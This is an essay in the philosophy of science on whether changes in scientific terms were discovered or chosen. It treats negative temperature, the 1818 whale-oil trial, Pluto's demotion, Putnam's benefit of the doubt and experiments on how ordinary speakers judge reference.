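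Temperatures below absolute zero were impossible on the gas scale. *Does classical thermodynamics need a third law?* (2026) explains that physicists first inferred absolute zero by extrapolating the volume of a gas to zero, so a lower temperature would have required a negative volume.

### The experiments and the dispute over entropy

In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reversed the magnetic field on a crystal of lithium fluoride too quickly for the nuclear spins to follow, which left most of them in the excited state. They described the spins as having a negative temperature, and in 1956 Norman Ramsey worked out the thermodynamics. In 2013 Simon Braun and colleagues reported a negative temperature for the motion of atoms in a very cold gas. Moving atoms can normally gain energy without limit, but these were in a lattice of laser light that capped their energy. The experimenters estimated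 the temperature by fitting a curve to the number of atoms at each energy.

In *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, Dunkel and Hilbert (2013) accepted both experiments but denied that either had produced a negative temperature. They argued that the curve fitted to the atoms gives Boltzmann's temperature, but that the true temperature is Gibbs's, because only Gibbs's entropy has the right mathematical relation to pressure and other forces in systems of every size.

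Their example is a single particle in a box of length L. Its energy levels are an²/L², where a is a constant and n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The force on the wall is the rate at which the energy falls as the box gets longer, which is 2E/L. Gibbs's count of states up to energy E is n, or L√(E/a). This gives kT = 2E and the correct force, 2E/L. Boltzmann's count gives kT = −2E and a force of −2E/L, so the particle would pull the wall inward.

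This is a serious objection to using Boltzmann's temperature for one particle. Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, replied that nobody should expect thermodynamics to apply to such a small system. They proved that Boltzmann's entropy passes the same test when the system is large. They also argued that an isolated system at a fixed energy never enters the lower-energy arrangements that Gibbs's count includes.

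Their main objection is that Gibbs's temperature doesn't reliably show whether two systems are in thermal equilibrium. If a gas and a group of mostly excited spins have the same Gibbs temperature, they should exchange no heat on contact, but the spins will heat the gas. And if 70 per cent of the spins are excited both in a set of 1,000 and in a set of 2,000, neither set will heat the other, even though Gibbs's temperature is about 10³⁶ times higher for the larger set.

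Dunkel and Hilbert had said that Gibbs's entropy cannot break the second law, because it stays constant in an isolated system whose energy and other conditions are fixed. Schneider, one of the physicists behind the 2013 experiment, also replied, with colleagues, in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014). They described a system that starts in its single highest energy state. A sudden disturbance then spreads it over lower states. Boltzmann's entropy rises from zero, as the second law requires, but Gibbs's entropy falls from its maximum.

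Later work has mostly supported the critics. *Critique of the Gibbs volume entropy and its implication* (2015) used a model with two energy levels to show that Boltzmann's temperature correctly predicts which way heat flows. *Comparative Microscopic Study of Entropies and their Production* (2024) simulated an ordinary system coupled to one with a negative temperature. The systems' Gibbs temperatures moved further apart over time, and Gibbs's entropy violated the second law. *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025) calls the concept of negative temperature "now broadly accepted" and cites experiments with spins, cold atoms, superfluids and light.

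### Whether negative temperature was discovered or chosen

Physicists' acceptance of negative temperatures does not show that the word "temperature" already covered them before 1951. The table below lists five things that physicists believed about temperature and entropy around 1900 and applies each count to large systems, including mostly excited ones.

| Old statement | Boltzmann's count | Gibbs's count |
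|---|---|---|
| Bodies at the same temperature exchange no heat on contact | True | False |
| The entropy of an isolated system does not fall | True | False |
| Heat flows by itself from the higher temperature to the lower | False | False |
| Temperature is never below zero | False | True |
| Entropy rises with energy | False | True |

Each mapping has one rule and three exceptions, so they are equally simple. But a small change removes one of Boltzmann's exceptions. If "higher temperature" means a higher value of −1/T, the third statement becomes true and the order of ordinary temperatures stays the same. If an exception counts for 5 units, this change makes Boltzmann's mapping simpler as long as the extra words count for less than 5. Gibbs's temperature can't be fixed in a similar way, because it does not by itself determine which way heat will flow.

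The count leaves out some of the changes to the laws of thermodynamics. *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) proposes new versions of the first and second laws that also cover negative temperatures. An engine connected to mostly excited spins can turn heat from a single source into work, which the old second law forbids. This is not perpetual motion, because exciting the spins first takes energy. What the engine can do is a fact about the spins, so it is a problem for the old law whichever count we use.

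Thomson and Joule's definition is better evidence of what speakers meant, since they wrote it almost a century before the experiments. Its first part, about bodies in contact, agrees with Boltzmann's temperature and not with Gibbs's, and so does its third part, about heat engines. Frenkel and Warren calculate that a reversible engine running between a negative and a positive temperature would take heat from both bodies. If it takes 900 joules from each, the heat it gives out to the second body is −900 joules, so the ratio of the temperatures is −1. Dunkel and Hilbert object that no real engine could switch the spins back and forth reversibly. Frenkel and Warren admit that this would be impossible in practice, but the engine in Thomson's definition was also imaginary.

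The second part conflicts with the third. Excited spins give heat to every ordinary body, so their temperature should be higher, but the engine ratio puts it below zero. Physicists kept the ratio and stopped treating a larger number as hotter. They could instead have kept larger numbers for hotter bodies and given up the ratio, by measuring temperature as −1/T, and described the same experiments equally well.

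Physicists seem to have discovered most of this extension and chosen the rest. They discovered that large, mostly excited systems can be in equilibrium with each other and that one quantity predicts when they will be, but they chose to write that quantity with a minus sign. Norton says that no magnitude close to temperature could serve equally well. Even this dispute hardly contradicts that claim for large systems, because Gibbs's candidate fails the test of equilibrium. For a single particle in a box, Gibbs's count gives the right force, and neither count was part of what Thomson meant by "temperature". The word probably had open texture in that case, and physicists may define it as they like.

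The best test of this conclusion would be how physicists reacted to negative temperatures when the idea was new. The chemist Lars Onsager proposed them for whirlpools in a fluid in 1949, before anyone had produced one in the laboratory. The case for discovery would be stronger if he and his readers thought the negative sign followed from the definition they already used. If they argued about whether such a system had a temperature at all, more of the extension was a choice. An experiment could also overturn the present view by showing that two large sets of mostly excited spins come to equilibrium with equal Gibbs temperatures but different Boltzmann temperatures.

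## Whether whales and Pluto were reclassified by discovery or by decision

Physicists argued about negative temperature in technical journals, but two other disputes over what a word covers took place in public. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, and in 2006 astronomers meeting in Prague voted on what a planet is. In both, people who agreed about most of the facts disagreed about the classification.

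### Maurice v. Judd

New York required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state, to protect the public from contaminated oil. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* gives the penalty as 25 dollars a barrel. Samuel Judd, a merchant, had three barrels of uninspected sperm whale oil. When the inspector, James Maurice, tried to collect the penalty, Judd answered that whales are not fish. The trial opened on 30 December, and newspapers from Maine to Arkansas reported on it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Whales on trial*.

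The historian Burnett (2009), summarizing his book *Trying Leviathan*, distinguishes four groups who claimed to know what a whale is: naturalists, whalers, merchants and ordinary New Yorkers. The leading naturalist, Samuel Latham Mitchill, was a former senator who had published research on fish. He testified for Judd that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Burnett explains in an interview, *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi 2008), that anatomists had recently begun to classify animals by their internal structure. A whale lives like a fish, but its flipper contains bones like those of a human hand.

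Many New Yorkers disliked a system that put people in the same class as whales. One of Maurice's lawyers warned that naturalists might next demand the vote for an orangutan. Burnett takes this as a thinly veiled reference to the dispute over whether free Black New Yorkers should vote.

The two whalers who testified disagreed. One, a captain proud of reading the encyclopedia, said that whales are obviously not fish. The other said that whalers had always called them fish. The merchants' testimony is harder to use as evidence of what the words meant, because Burnett found that two rival groups in the city had turned the trial into a test case.

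The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the judge, Richard Riker, delayed his ruling because the legislature was considering a new law. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the new trial. His inference was weak, since legislators might have changed the wording because the old wording was unclear. Maurice resigned because he thought the job was worth too little under the new law.

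The verdict is good evidence about usage because the jurors had heard Mitchill's correction and did not follow it. But they had to interpret "fish oil" in a statute, not "fish" in general. A juror could have agreed with Mitchill about whales and still thought the legislators had meant to include whale oil.

Burnett told Najafi that in the 1820s and 1830s American whalers generally used "whale" only for species they could hunt at a profit. A whaler could write in his logbook that he had seen plenty of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms but no whales, although a sulphur-bottom is a blue whale. The simplest translation keeps the word "whale" and makes every such entry false. To capture what the whalers meant, a historian needs a longer rule that mentions what a crew could catch and sell.

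### Whether "fish" ever excluded whales

In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that whales used to be fish and no longer are. He thinks that "fish" is an ordinary word that doesn't correspond to any scientific category. The Oxford English Dictionary gives a popular sense, an animal that lives only in water, and a scientific one, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills. Dupré doubts that the second is scientific, because some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only about a tenth of its oxygen from water through its gills. He thinks that the lungfish's descendants would still be fish even if they lost their gills completely.

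According to Dupré, people now exclude whales from the fish because they believe scientists discovered what fish are, which he thinks scientists could not do. But once nearly all educated speakers refuse to call a whale a fish, the word "fish" no longer covers whales. On this view, neither the jurors who counted whales as fish in 1818 nor modern speakers are wrong.

The history supports Dupré's view of the older usage. Aristotle knew that dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, and the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus classed whales as mammals in 1758. So people went on calling whales fish even though the facts that supposedly showed otherwise had long been available.

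Suppose a historian has five old statements, which say that salmon, sharks, whales, limpets and oysters are fish. Mapping "fish" to animals that live only in water makes all five true, while mapping it to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills makes three false. If a rule counts for 10 units and an exception for 5, the first mapping totals 10 and the second 25. The first is simpler whatever the penalty for an exception, and it agrees with how people used the word. It would be a mistake to assume that "fish" had its modern referents just because the word survived, as it would be for "planet" before Copernicus.

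A defender of the traditional view would reply that earlier speakers were trying to name a natural kind but were wrong about its members, like a miner who mistakes pyrite for gold. On this view, the later discovery that whales descend from land mammals shows that the old grouping was a mistake. But this discovery can't explain why naturalists changed the classification, because Linnaeus changed it a century before Darwin published his theory of common descent.

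Ancestry also doesn't separate whales from fish. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes Soares's 2021 argument on Twitter that the most recent common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish is also an ancestor of dolphins, frogs, birds and humans. A salmon is more closely related to a whale than to a shark, so any complete branch of the family tree that contains salmon and sharks also contains whales. To exclude whales, we have to remove the part of the branch whose members moved onto land. Leaving that part out is a choice, even though biologists discovered where it begins.

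The traditional reply is right about a narrower claim, that anyone who thought whales were more closely related to salmon than to cows was wrong. But few speakers in 1818 can have been talking about descent when they called a whale a fish.

Taylor (2019) argues in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* that the question is misplaced because "fish" is not a legitimate category for scientists or anyone else. He considers a classification legitimate only if it serves the purpose people have for it and no rival serves that purpose better. People have different purposes, so more than one classification can be legitimate. For example, some Alaskan islands have bears descended from female polar bears and male brown bears. A biologist tracing how genes spread will group these bears with both species, but one studying how bears adapt to their surroundings will group them only with brown bears.

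Taylor may be right that "fish" is a poor category. New York's legislators replaced "fish oil" with a narrower term, perhaps because the broad one did not suit their purpose. But a word for a poor category can still have a referent, so the category's faults do not show that the jurors were mistaken about what "fish" covered.

Two English philosophers also heard about the trial and disagreed about how people should speak. William Whewell was content to let whalers and scientists use the words in their own ways, while John Stuart Mill wanted their usage to converge, as it later did. Neither position required the whalers to have been wrong about whales.

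### Ceres, Pluto and the vote of 2006

Astronomers removed Ceres from the list of planets long before they removed Pluto. Giuseppe Piazzi discovered it between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, and astronomers took it for a planet. Antena 3's *Șeful NASA, Jared Isaacman, spune că luptă pentru Pluto* notes that they began to doubt this when they found a similar object, Pallas. By 1851 they knew of fifteen such bodies, now called asteroids, and almanacs were beginning to list them separately.

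Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930. Percival Lowell had predicted a distant planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, according to NDTV's *NASA Chief Calls For Making Pluto A Planet Again*. Lowell expected it to be several times as massive as the Earth, but Pluto has only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's mass, far too little to cause those irregularities. On Lewis's view, Lowell's name for his predicted planet, "Planet X", therefore referred to nothing. "Pluto" clearly referred to the body Tombaugh had photographed, but it was uncertain what sort of body it was.

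From 1992 onwards, astronomers found many more icy bodies in the Kuiper belt, a region beyond Neptune. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, reports that one of them, Eris, is about a third more massive than Pluto. This made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming celestial bodies, adopted three conditions. A planet must:

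1. orbit the Sun;
2. have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round;
3. have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the IAU classed it as a dwarf planet, along with Ceres and Eris.

An earlier draft required only that a planet be nearly round, orbit a star, and be neither a star nor a moon. It would have raised the number of planets from nine to twelve by adding Ceres, Eris and Pluto's companion Charon. Another proposal would have called the eight largest bodies "classical planets", so that dwarf planets could count as planets too. The members in Prague rejected that proposal, then voted 237 to 157 to make Pluto a dwarf planet.

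A classification can be adopted by vote without being arbitrary. For example, a committee chose nuclear charge as the criterion for chemical elements in 1923, and this did not make the list of elements arbitrary.

### Rival definitions of a planet

The IAU's wording has obvious defects. *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish* (Wong 2026) points out that the first condition excludes planets of other stars. The third might exclude even Jupiter, which shares its orbit with hundreds of thousands of asteroids called Trojans. In 2019 Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, argued that no planet clears its orbit completely. Wong replies that the condition concerns gravitational dominance. Jupiter's gravity holds the Trojans in place, whereas Neptune's gravity governs the timing of Pluto's orbit.

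Jean-Luc Margot made dominance measurable in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015). He estimated whether a body is massive enough to clear its orbit during its star's lifetime. For a body that orbits the Sun, his measure is approximately

Π = 807m / a^(9/8),

where m is the body's mass and a its average distance from the Sun, with both equal to 1 for the Earth. A body that scores more than 1 can clear its orbit. The Earth scores 807 and Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, scores 54, but Ceres scores only 0.04 and Pluto 0.03. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 10, or to 0.1, would not change the list. As with Norton's bag of coins, the gap is so wide that the exact line hardly matters. The full formula includes the star's mass, so astronomers can use it for other planetary systems.

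In 2024 Margot and two colleagues proposed a definition that relies mainly on mass. Under it, a planet must orbit a star or the remains of one and have a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Mercury qualifies, with about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, but Pluto, with 1.3 × 10²², does not.

The planetary scientist Philip Metzger and colleagues prefer a geophysical definition, under which a planet is any body massive enough to be round but too small to shine like a star, whatever it orbits. They argue that this category is more useful to geologists because the mass that makes a body round also makes complex geology possible. They add that astronomers often called large moons planets from Galileo's time until the early twentieth century.

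David Grinspoon, another planetary scientist, also thinks the definition should depend on a body's own properties. BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again* reports his objection that the Earth spent hundreds of millions of years with small bodies in its orbit. The same article describes a December 2025 study that counts about 150 planets under a geological definition, including Ceres and the moons Titan and Europa. Pearson adds that our Moon might qualify.

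We can compare the simplicity of the definitions using twelve statements that most people accepted in 2005: that each of the nine familiar planets is a planet, that Ceres and the Moon are not, and that other stars have planets. Each condition in a definition counts for 10 units, and each exception for 5.

| Definition | Planets of the Sun | Conditions | Statements made false | Covers other stars? | Total |
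|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAU, 2006 | 8 | 3 | Pluto is a planet; other stars have planets | No | 40 |
| Draft of 2006 | At least 12 | 3 | Ceres is not a planet | Yes | 35 |
| Margot and colleagues, 2024 | 8 | 3 | Pluto is a planet | Yes | 35 |
| Geophysical | About 150 | 2 | Ceres is not a planet; the Moon is not a planet | Yes | 30 |

The geophysical definition has the lowest total only because the list of statements mentions just one moon. Adding the statements that Titan and Europa are not planets would raise its total to 40 and leave the others unchanged. The IAU's definition has a higher total than Margot's whatever the penalty for an exception, because it has the same number of conditions and makes one more statement false. Economy is therefore a good reason to reword the IAU's definition, but we cannot use it to decide whether Pluto is a planet.

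### What astronomers found and what they chose

Astronomers discovered that Pluto is small, that it belongs to a belt of similar bodies, and that eight bodies dominate their orbits by a wide margin. They chose to make this dominance a condition for being a planet. Margot and Metzger can accept the same masses and orbits and still disagree about what "planet" should mean, so measuring Pluto more accurately would not settle their dispute.

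Taylor's test may allow both definitions, since researchers who study how planetary systems form have different interests from geologists. But Taylor uses the test to reject astrologers' classification of the Sun and Moon as planets, because it does not help them predict events or personalities, which is their purpose.

Wong argues that Pluto's history disqualifies it as a planet, because Neptune's gravity disturbed the Kuiper belt just as Jupiter's kept the material of the asteroid belt from forming a single planet. He compares this with the classification of whales, but the comparison weakens his case. Whales share a branch of the family tree with salmon, so someone has to decide which part of their history matters before it can exclude them from the fish, and the same kind of decision is needed to exclude Pluto from the planets.

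Whether earlier astronomers were wrong to call Pluto a planet depends largely on why their predecessors demoted Ceres. The usual account is that Ceres turned out to be one of many bodies in the same region. If that was already a reason to withhold the word "planet" in 1930, astronomers misapplied their own standard to Pluto because they did not know about its neighbours. Metzger and colleagues dispute this account. They found that research papers commonly called asteroids planets until the 1950s, and they argue that scientists stopped because they had learned how much asteroids differ geologically from larger planets.

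The 2006 vote suggests that existing usage had not settled whether Pluto was a planet. The astronomers in Prague knew about Eris and the Kuiper belt, and more than a third of those who voted on Pluto still opposed the change. This fits LaPorte's view that later speakers make an old word more precise. It seems that calling Pluto a planet was reasonable by the loose standards of 1930, and that the IAU chose a stricter one.

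NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, now wants to reverse that choice. In March 2026 he said he would support a presidential order to restore Pluto's status as a planet, and on 28 April he told a Senate committee that he wanted this change and that NASA was preparing papers on the subject. La Nación's *Jared Isaacman, administrador de la NASA* reports that he did not describe the papers' contents and that any formal change would depend on the IAU. In August, n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) reported that he was still seeking the change, mainly for the sake of national honour, since Pluto was the only planet discovered by an American. Tombaugh discovered the same body whatever people call it, and national honour is a reason to prefer one use of the word "planet" rather than evidence of what it meant in 1930.

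A historian trying to tell a discovery from a decision should look for standards that people stated before they knew the answer. The case for discovery would be stronger for whales if writers before 1800 had often said that a whale would not count as a fish if it had a mammal's skeleton. If astronomers between 1930 and 1992 had often said that Pluto would not count as a planet if it had many similar neighbours, the IAU would have been applying a rule that astronomers already accepted. If most of them had never considered the possibility, or had said that Pluto would still be a planet, the members who voted in Prague were making a new rule.

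## Who decides what earlier scientists meant

The astronomers in Prague were voting on how they themselves would use the word "planet". Priestley and Bohr have no say in how later writers interpret their terms, and most of those writers believe the theories that replaced theirs. A historian who says that Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen is relying on chemistry that nobody knew in 1774.

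### The benefit of the doubt

Putnam (1975) argues in *What Is "Realism"?* that we have to use current theory to decide what earlier scientists' terms referred to, asking, "And what other theory can we use but our own present theory?" Kuhn had written as if the terms of each theory refer to things in that theory's own world, but Putnam pointed out that no scientific theory includes such worlds. So anyone who asks what Bohr meant by "electron" has to look for the referent among the things that exist according to present physics.

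Nothing in present physics exactly fits Bohr's early description of an electron as always having both a definite position and a definite momentum. Putnam therefore relied on the principle of the benefit of the doubt, which assumes that speakers would have accepted a reasonable reformulation of a mistaken description. He added that it must be clear how to reformulate the description, and that there must be only one way to do it.

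Bohr's "electron" easily qualifies as referring to what we now call electrons. They have the charge and mass he expected, each hydrogen atom contains one, and they carry the current in a wire. Putnam also had evidence from Bohr, who kept using the word in the quantum mechanics of the 1930s without suggesting that he meant something different by it. Putnam reached the same conclusion about Mendel's "gene" and Dalton's "atom", but not about "phlogiston" or "ether".

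Hao is right that Putnam never said what makes a reformulation reasonable. Putnam's condition that the description can be reformulated in only one way is part of an answer. It excludes "phlogiston", since hydrogen, electrons and energy each fit some of what chemists said about it, but it does not settle the case of "mass", which has two good candidate referents. It also does not explain why Putnam excluded "ether", for which the electromagnetic field is the only serious candidate.

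According to Hao, the philosopher David Cummiskey suggested that a rough description picks out something real if a successful theory that uses the term goes on to develop that description. This criterion works for "electron", but it gives too much weight to whether scientists happened to keep a word. Chemists developed Priestley's account of his gas in great detail, but under the name "oxygen".

Putnam's remark about Mendel shows how easily the principle can go beyond the evidence. Putnam wrote that the modern gene is what Mendel intended to talk about, and added that it is certainly what Mendel should have intended. Mendel's papers can support the first claim, but the second is a judgement by his successors and would be just as true if he had meant something else.

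If no theoretical term from more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then today's terms probably don't either. Putnam thought that a theory of reference should block this inference, and he also counted that as a justification for the principle. Douven (1999), in *A Critique of Putnam's Principle of the Benefit of Doubt*, argues that the principle has no justification and cannot be given one as it stands. He seems right at least about this justification, because evidence of what a scientist meant comes from facts such as Bohr's later use of the word, not from a wish to avoid a conclusion.

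### Charity and the principle of humanity

Putnam treated his principle as a form of charity. The simplest version of charity favours the interpretation that makes as many of a speaker's statements true as possible. In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different policy, the principle of humanity, under which we should interpret people so that their beliefs make sense given what they had seen and wanted, even if many of those beliefs turn out to be false.

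An example adapted from Grandy shows how the principles of charity and humanity differ. A guest arrives at a party and says, "The man drinking a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of her is a dentist drinking water from a martini glass. The only man actually drinking a martini is a philosopher, who is out of sight in the garden. Under the principle of charity, her phrase refers to the man in the garden, because that makes her statement true. Under the principle of humanity, it refers to the dentist, because anyone could mistake the water in his glass for a martini, whereas she had no way of knowing about the man in the garden.

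The mapping to the man in the garden is also simpler, even though she was surely talking about the dentist. If a rule counts for 10 units and an exception for 5, that mapping totals 10, because it needs one rule and no exceptions. The mapping to the dentist totals 20, because it needs a rule and two exceptions, one because he isn't drinking a martini and one because he isn't a philosopher.

Carnot's claim that an engine uses up no caloric is a similar case. The principle of charity supports translating "caloric" as "entropy", because that makes the claim true. The principle of humanity supports "heat", because we can explain how an engineer in 1824 came to think that engines conserve heat, but not how he could have had entropy in mind.

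The principle of humanity also suggests a better test of what Putnam calls a "reasonable" reformulation. A reformulation is reasonable if we can explain how someone in contact with the thing came to describe it wrongly. This test counts against mapping "phlogiston" to oxygen, because "dephlogisticated air" would then mean air without oxygen, and we would have to explain why Priestley gave that name to oxygen itself.

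A mistake can be intelligible even if the thing it is about doesn't exist. After his success with Neptune, it made sense for Le Verrier to believe in Vulcan, but there was no such planet. A historian can therefore use the principle of humanity to reject candidate referents, though it doesn't guarantee that any will be left.

### Whether hindsight guarantees the answer

Stanford's objection to scientific realism also applies to judgements about reference. Realists use present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success. Stanford objects that this method almost guarantees they will find that the parts that produced the success were the true ones.

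Votsis (2011) argues in *The Prospective Stance in Realism* that if the only way to identify the successful parts of a theory is to see which ones survived, then success and survival are bound to coincide, and the realist's claim becomes trivial.

Suppose a historian asks whether Maxwell's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. She drops the belief that the ether is a material substance from the core description of "ether" because the field is not material. She then concludes that the field satisfies the description. Because she used the field to write the description, the fit is no evidence that Maxwell was talking about the field.

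Counting exceptions makes the comparison less sensitive to which beliefs a historian leaves out. The belief that the ether is material is false whether "ether" names the field or nothing, so it adds the same amount to both totals, and omitting it does not change which mapping is simpler. But a historian can still bias the comparison by omitting beliefs that are false under only one mapping.

Putnam's paper contains a partial answer to Stanford, based on an argument Putnam took from the philosopher Richard Boyd. A new theory has to preserve the old theory's correct predictions, but it can do that without making the old laws even approximately true. Preserving those laws as a special case is often the hardest way to do it. When scientists manage this, as they did with Fresnel's formula for reflected light, the agreement is not a product of hindsight. Stanford's objection is therefore strongest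 where a historian has had to choose which parts of a vague description to keep, and weaker where a law survives intact.

Historians can be accused of choosing whichever criterion suits them for what an earlier scientist meant. Their best protection is a statement the scientist made before the theory changed, such as Kekulé's remark that chemical atoms might turn out to have parts.

### From reference to existence

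Many philosophers want to draw further conclusions from these judgements. They argue that because an old term referred, the thing it named exists, or that what people said about it was true. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, object to all arguments of this kind. They find the same three steps in each of them:

1. A philosopher adopts a theory of what reference is.
2. The philosopher uses it to show that some term refers, or that it does not.
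3. The philosopher draws a conclusion about existence or truth.

The third step needs a further premise, for example that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. This premise seems obvious, and Bishop and Stich accept it, but they object that nobody has shown that the relation described in the first step makes it true.

The dispute over whether beliefs exist shows how a conclusion about what exists can depend on a theory of reference. Suppose our everyday psychology is badly wrong about what beliefs do. Some philosophers think a theoretical term refers only to things with most of the properties the theory describes, so they conclude that "belief" refers to nothing and that there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who prefers a causal theory of reference, thinks the word probably refers to some information-carrying state inside us, and concludes that beliefs do exist.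 The two sides can agree about everything that happens in the brain. Both assume that "belief" refers to something if and only if beliefs exist. Their accounts of reference pick out different relations, so this assumption can be true on at most one of them, and neither side has argued that it is true on its own account.

Bishop and Stich make the same criticism of Kitcher. Suppose Priestley said that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air. Kitcher would conclude that this statement was true, because on his theory "dephlogisticated air" could refer to oxygen, which does support combustion better. But that conclusion follows only if the relation Kitcher calls "reference" is connected to truth in the usual way.

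In reply to Bishop and Stich, Kitcher suggested that a philosopher can reason from a speaker's behaviour to a referent, and from the referent to truth, just as Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from the motion of Uranus and then inferred where in the sky it would be. Bishop and Stich answer that well-confirmed physics supported both of Le Verrier's steps, but no such theory supports Kitcher's.

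This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to prove that something exists by studying words, but much less serious for a historian. Chemists concluded that oxygen exists and phlogiston does not by collecting gases and weighing metals, without consulting a theory of reference. A historian can start from their results and ask which of these things, if any, Priestley was talking about. Ladyman also separates the question of what exists from the question of what terms refer to when he denies that the reference of theoretical terms is the key to formulating realism.

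A historian who adds that Priestley's statement was true still needs a theory of reference to support that claim. She could reject any theory that wrongly classifies old statements as true or false, but then she would have to know which statements were true before choosing a theory.

### Anachronism and the operations scientists performed

Historians call an account "Whiggish" if it treats the past as a series of steps towards the present. In *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, Hricko (2016) argues that it would be Whiggish to say that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to free electrons, but not to say that it sometimes referred to hydrogen. He proposes that a theoretical term refers by means of the operations scientists use to identify its supposed referent.

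Cavendish and Kirwan could drop iron into acid, collect the gas and burn it. If they identified the gas as phlogiston, on Hricko's view the word referred to hydrogen when they used it that way. No chemist of the time had a procedure for isolating or testing for electrons, so Hricko's view rules out translating "phlogiston" as "electrons", despite the simplicity of that translation.

Using modern vocabulary does not by itself make a mapping Whiggish. A historian who says that "gold" named the element with 79 protons is referring to something that ancient goldsmiths could handle and test, even though they had never heard of protons. The mistake is to assign a word to something that its users had no means of picking out. Hricko's proposal still relies on present theory, since we need modern chemistry to know that the gas was hydrogen. But the historian uses the old laboratory notes to determine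 which sample or effect the word applied to, and modern chemistry only to identify it.

The proposal works less well when a word is associated with several operations. Chemists also thought they transferred phlogiston when they heated a calx with charcoal, a procedure that doesn't require hydrogen. If each operation fixes its own referent, "phlogiston" named different things in different experiments, although chemists used the word because they thought the same substance was involved in all of them. Hricko's "sometimes" is therefore important. Hydrogen may be the right referent when a chemist used the word to label a jar of gas, but not when a chemist used it to explain why metals shine.

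Hao agrees that operations matter. She thinks Priestley succeeded in referring to oxygen largely because he isolated it, and she points out that his method still produces oxygen. But she warns against equating successful reference with a successful operation, because a realist could then say nothing about the world except that certain procedures work. She also requires the old theory to have got something right about why the experiment worked.

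### Experiments on ordinary speakers

The causal theory owes much of its influence to the judgement that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Since about 2010, researchers have asked whether people outside philosophy agree. *Ambiguous Reference* (Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, 2016) draws on experimental work to argue that natural kind terms have two readings. On one, a term refers to whatever its causal history connects it to, and on the other, it refers to whatever fits a description. The conversational setting determines which reading people adopt.

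Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), tested a similar idea in more detail. They recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about Twin Earth versions of gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories, the sample looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different inner nature. Participants could say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was not. These are the answers to the look-alike stories from participants who passed two comprehension checks (391 people passed across all the stories):

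| Kind | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of those asked about water gave Putnam's answer. When the liquid did not even look like water, 81 per cent said it was not water.

The mixed answer was the longest of the three and the only one that let people avoid choosing. In a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the look-alikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which the sample belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it truly does not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues admit that people may just have thought of the liquid as a borderline case, as they might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a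 sense and not tall in a sense.

Their later experiments are more convincing because they varied the purpose of the classification. They told some of 456 participants that a university had to supply students with water for a science test, and others that a town restricted home pools of water. Other participants read similar stories about gold and tigers. People were more willing to count the look-alike as a member of the kind when the story involved a local law than when it involved a science test. The researchers found the same difference with genetically modified salmon, among 150 people recruited online and 193 graduate students, most at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

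Koch and Wiegmann, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, gave participants versions of Twin Earth in which speakers constantly misapply "water" or "salt" to a different substance. Participants' judgements about which statements were true fitted the view that the word eventually comes to refer to the new substance, not the view that its original samples fix its reference for good. The word "jade" seems to have a history of this kind.

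These results count against the claim that everyone shares Putnam's judgement, but they have much less bearing on what Priestley or Bohr meant. The graduate students came from subjects such as economics, political science and neuroscience, so the study did not test how biologists who classify salmon use the word. The participants also read stories that included the hidden facts, whereas scientists in the past had to use their words without knowing them. Putnam thought ordinary speakers leave hard cases to experts, so an ordinary speaker's uncertainty about a strange liquid does not show that chemists are uncertain too.

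Genoveva Martí questions more generally what philosophers should do with people's first reactions, which are what experimenters usually collect. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* avoids part of this problem by studying usage instead, which is closer to the evidence in a scientist's old notebook.

The most useful result for historians is that purpose affects how people classify things. If the same people classify a fish differently for a laboratory and for a market, an old customs record and an old chemistry lecture may use the same word differently. The New York jurors were applying an inspection law, and the experiments suggest that such a setting would have made them pay more attention to whale oil as a commodity than to the whale's anatomy.

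### Changing the order of the evidence

A historian can also check a mapping by asking whether the earlier speakers would have accepted it regardless of the order in which they learned the later discoveries. If so, the mapping probably reflects how they already used the word. If the order would have changed their answer, their usage may have left the question open, as it did for Wilson's islanders, whose word for aeroplanes depended on where they first saw one.

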